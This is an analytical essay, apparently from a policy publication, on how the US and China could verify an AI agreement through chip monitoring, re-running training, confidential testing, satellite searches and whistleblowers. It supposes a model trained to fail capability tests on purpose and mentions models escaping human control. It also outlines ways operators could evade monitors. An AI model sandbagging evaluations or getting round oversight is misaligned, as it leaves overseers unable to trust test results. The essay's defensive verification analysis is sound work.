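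*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data-centre inspections as deployable now and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, but adds that they take a lot of labour and leave sites unmonitored between visits. Cameras and jointly guarded exits could fill those gaps, as they did at missile factories under American–Soviet arms treaties. Even then, inspectors who count chips would learn only what the chips could do, not how they are used.

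A chip could also report its location by replying to signals from servers around the world, which would time the replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so anyone who extracts the key can make another machine answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this method would be ready in two to four years.

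American export controls offer a chance to practise verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses video inspections of data centres and audits of the computing power that cloud companies provide to customers, and suggests that both could later help verify an AI agreement. But the practice would be one-sided. A Chinese or Malaysian buyer may accept video inspections because it wants the chips, while a treaty between equals would also require the United States to admit Chinese inspectors to its data centres.

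### Watching what the chips do

On-chip monitoring relies on security features such as secure boot, which lets a chip start only if its basic software carries an approved signature. That software can log the chip's work and sign the log with the chip's secret key. No other method gives such a detailed view, but this one requires a lot of trust in the manufacturer. China would have to believe that an American designer had left no secret way in, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei. Governments might also have to replace many older chips. A quicker alternative is to seal an existing chip and a small, separate monitoring processor in a box that destroys the chip if opened. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

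Off-chip monitoring measures signals outside the chip, such as data traffic or electric current. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for the cables that connect a data centre with the outside world. It works in four steps:

1. The device calculates a fingerprint of every message that enters or leaves.
2. The foreign inspectors receive only the fingerprints, and the operator stores the messages.
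3. The inspectors later pick some fingerprints at random.
4. The operator submits the matching messages to a secure facility, which checks them and reports only whether they comply.

If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however heavy the traffic. The operator can watch everything the inspectors receive through a passive splitter in the optical fibre, so the two sides don't need a single processor that both trust. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of a secret computation out of the building by cable, but it would not prevent the computation itself, and guards would still have to stop anyone from leaving with a finished model on a disk.

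Electric current reveals less about the operator's secrets. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a researcher recorded the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip during training, inference (running a finished model to answer users) and work unrelated to AI. In some recordings, training was hidden inside declared inference, as a cheating operator would try to do. Detecting this would be much harder across thousands of chips run by a hostile state than on one chip in a laboratory. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could disguise training as inference by making the training perhaps 20% slower. They suggest letting an inspector read the code once while recording the signals of approved work, then investigate only if later signals differ.

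They consider limits on data traffic more promising. An operator would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inference needs little traffic between groups because the answers are short. But in conventional large-scale training, all the groups must repeatedly share the adjustments they have calculated for the model.

Suppose a group produces 100,000 tokens a second and each takes 200 bytes to send, so the group's outside connection is limited to 20 megabytes a second. A model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, has 800 gigabytes of adjustments. Sending them once would take 11 hours, and training requires many thousands of rounds. But if a developer compressed the adjustments a hundredfold and shared them only every 300 steps, each exchange would take under seven minutes. At ten seconds a step, the limit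 would slow training by only about 13%. Researchers are working on such methods for commercial reasons, so inspectors could not rely on one fixed limit for long.

### Re-running a declared computation

Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. The developer saves the model at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used in between, and gives the inspectors fingerprints of these records. The inspectors choose some intervals at random, and computers trusted by both sides repeat the training from one saved version to the next. If the result matches the later saved version, that part of the declaration is probably true.

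If a run of 10²⁶ operations were divided into 10,000 equal intervals, repeating 300 of them would give a 95% chance of catching a developer who had falsified 1% of the 10,000. The repetition would take 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 87 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips. That cluster would hold some of the most valuable software in both countries, and neither government would want the other to build it. Small differences in how chips round numbers can also change the result when an honest run is repeated, and a developer could try to hide work within the allowance for those differences.

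The hardware engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot of this method. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes the pilot, which combines repeated computation with network taps on a rack of H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test bed of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its results, including negative ones. Lucid's project is especially useful because a method that works with a cooperative operator may fail against one who tries to cheat.

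Inspectors could combine these methods to account for everything a site's chips did. If the operator of the site with 29,000 chips proved that 95% of its capacity over 100 days went to permitted work, 5 × 10²⁴ operations would remain unaccounted for. That is far too few for a secret run of 10²⁶ operations, but it could be enough to exceed a much lower limit.

### Proving a test result

Confidential computing, a security feature of some recent chips, lets two parties combine secrets without showing them to each other. For example, a Chinese institute could supply encrypted hacking tasks and an American company could supply an encrypted model. After both approved the test program, the chip would decrypt the tasks and the model internally, run the program and release only the score. It would also sign a fingerprint of the model's weights. The company's servers could later produce the same kind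 of fingerprint for the model in daily use, and a match would show that the two models were identical.

AISI has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues. The participants were on good terms. Baker and colleagues expect current versions of confidential computing to be hackable. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart reported that Nvidia's version worked on only one chip at a time, while frontier models need many.

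Fingerprints are also too strict for some purposes, because developers often adjust their models slightly between testing and release. The fingerprints would then differ, and inspectors would know that the model had changed but not whether the change mattered. A secure record of every modification could help, but nobody has yet made one that would satisfy a rival state.

Even a proven score may mislead. If a developer trained its model to fail hacking tests, the chip would correctly certify a score of 12% for a model capable of scoring 60%. Scher and Thiergart regard secure testing as a narrow technical problem and effective testing as a long scientific one. They add that it may be impossible to prove that a test has drawn out everything a sufficiently advanced model can do.

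### Looking for undeclared sites

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden data centres without the other state's permission. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling towers, which look odd on a building of about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for spotting data centres in satellite images that found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

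These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on one public analysis, and spy agencies may do better. But a government that detects a hidden site through a spy or an intercepted call may be unable to show anyone its evidence.

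Whistleblowers can reveal almost any kind of violation, including ones that no instrument measures. States could offer them asylum and safe ways to report, and international inspectors could interview staff on neutral ground. If 500 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is over 99%. With 20 people it is 18%, and a government would pick those 20 for their loyalty, which would lower the chance further.

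### How efficiency gains help a hidden site

Small sites are the hardest to find, and they become more useful every year as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a state hides 1,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Training with 10²⁶ operations would take them about eight years, so inspectors could ignore the site if training methods stayed the same. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, as one estimate has it, the same capability will take one thirty-sixth of the compute after two years, and the site could reach it in about 80 days. With a threefold yearly improvement, it would need about 320 days, which is still short enough to be worrying.

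Some researchers conclude that compute limits will fail because developers will keep finding more efficient methods, a hidden group will learn of them, and inspectors cannot find small sites. The first two premises are likely to hold as long as companies and universities keep publishing. The third fits the evidence from satellites, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail.

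But after two years, the hidden site would match a capability that was by then two years old. Baker and colleagues accept that no limit can hold back a given capability forever. They want verification to cover the most advanced models, so that governments learn what those models can do and prepare defences before the capabilities spread. This argument is convincing for hacking, where companies can repair software in the meantime. It is much weaker if the danger is a model that escapes human control, or if nobody uses the extra time.

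Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a more drastic answer. The draft treaty, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that enforced these rules:

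- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations requires approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips in one place must keep them in a monitored facility.
- Research that advances towards superintelligence, or that would make the treaty harder to verify, is illegal.

The last rule, the research ban, addresses the efficiency problem. Sixteen chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, after two years the same chips could match the result in about 50 days, and the chip limit would lose most of its purpose. If the ban slowed the gains to 1.5-fold a year, they would still need more than two years.

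The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would have serious drawbacks. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, took four to five times the compute it would permit, so nobody could legally train another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would also mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, risking leaks of sensitive information, and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. They consider all this better than a race to superintelligence, but admit that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

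The research ban would also be much harder to check than the chip limit. A few people can develop a better training method with small experiments, and the treaty requires no approval for runs below 10²² operations. Sixteen chips could complete a run of about that size in 18 days or so. Governments would therefore have to monitor researchers as well as machines. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development or advanced chip-making. Monitoring that few people is conceivable, but it would severely restrict scientific freedom. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is close, or that it would be so dangerous, has little reason to accept such a restriction.

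### Access now or technology first

People who think verification is already workable assume that governments want an agreement badly enough to let inspectors in. Inspectors could then count chips, read the code and, if still in doubt, have the power cut off. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often replace technology that does not exist yet, and that many agreements could therefore be verified even if governments needed them very soon.

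Others expect years of development first, because they assume states will insist on protecting their code and models. Inspectors would then depend on secure chips and network taps. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably bypass these until research has made substantial progress. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) also calls for more research and testing, involving government and industry.

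The two positions are closer than they sound. Scher and Thiergart also believe most of the methods they studied need years of work, and Baker and colleagues agree that whistleblower programmes need no new technology. They disagree about how much a frightened government would let a rival see, which engineering cannot settle. With access, two states could probably check a cap on the size of training runs at large declared sites today. Even full access would not yet let them check a cap on dangerous capability, because the tests for it are too weak.

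Sceptics doubt that states can agree on inspections that give enough access to catch cheating without exposing too many secrets. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and inspectors might be spies. The negotiators gave up on banning underground tests, and that year's treaty banned only other kinds of nuclear test. Daley thinks AI will make such disputes worse. As analysis improves, inspectors can catch more cheating with the same data, but they can also infer more secrets from it, so the host will want to share less. Domestic opponents of an agreement can then point to the remaining doubt and demand more intrusive checks.

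This objection is strong against reading code or copying training records. It is weaker against counting chips, since knowing where a data centre is rarely helps a competitor much. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, which was far more sensitive. Fingerprints and confidential computing are meant to protect code and training records, but until they have withstood serious attacks, a cautious government has good reason not to rely on them to protect its best model.

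Daley's own example is a more modest agreement in which each state announces very large training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them, but neither has to limit what it builds. Such notice is useful if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A leader that expects to win outright gains nothing by notifying its rival, however well the agreement can be verified.

### What governments have said

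Governments have said little about how they would check compliance with an AI agreement. When US Vice President JD Vance was asked in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Verification is supposed to solve that problem, but Vance did not propose a solution.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold talks on AI. Asia Society notes in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* that Beijing announced the talks as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had issued no matching statement. It expects disputes over access and verification. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Chip export controls were not part of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).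 A week later, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue and an incident channel (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese company during a test. But each government learns only what the other decides to report. In November, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how that will work. The agreement would be very hard to verify, because counting chips or certifying test scores doesn't show whether an officer really considered a decision or simply approved a machine's recommendation.

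McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations article *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls. Bad faith is a reason to insist on verification, and the Cold War superpowers developed ways to verify arms limits while they deeply distrusted each other. But inspections require consent, so if McGuire is right, any plan that depends on inspectors having access is less likely to work.

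The most direct request for verification tools has come from the companies' own staff. On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, and there were more than 1,200 by the next. Amodei and Pachocki signed. The signatories say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

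The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy expert who had spoken to many of them and said they wanted the option to pause rather than a pause. No company can slow down alone without losing ground to less careful rivals, so the signatories want a neutral way to confirm that every company is slowing down. Like Amodei's plan, such a slowdown would favour the current leaders, but both main studies support the signatories' claim that the tools are missing.

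The transformative abilities that Pachocki expects could be months away, but secure monitoring hardware may take years. To verify a limit before that hardware is ready, the two governments would have to rely on inspectors, cameras, satellites and people willing to talk.
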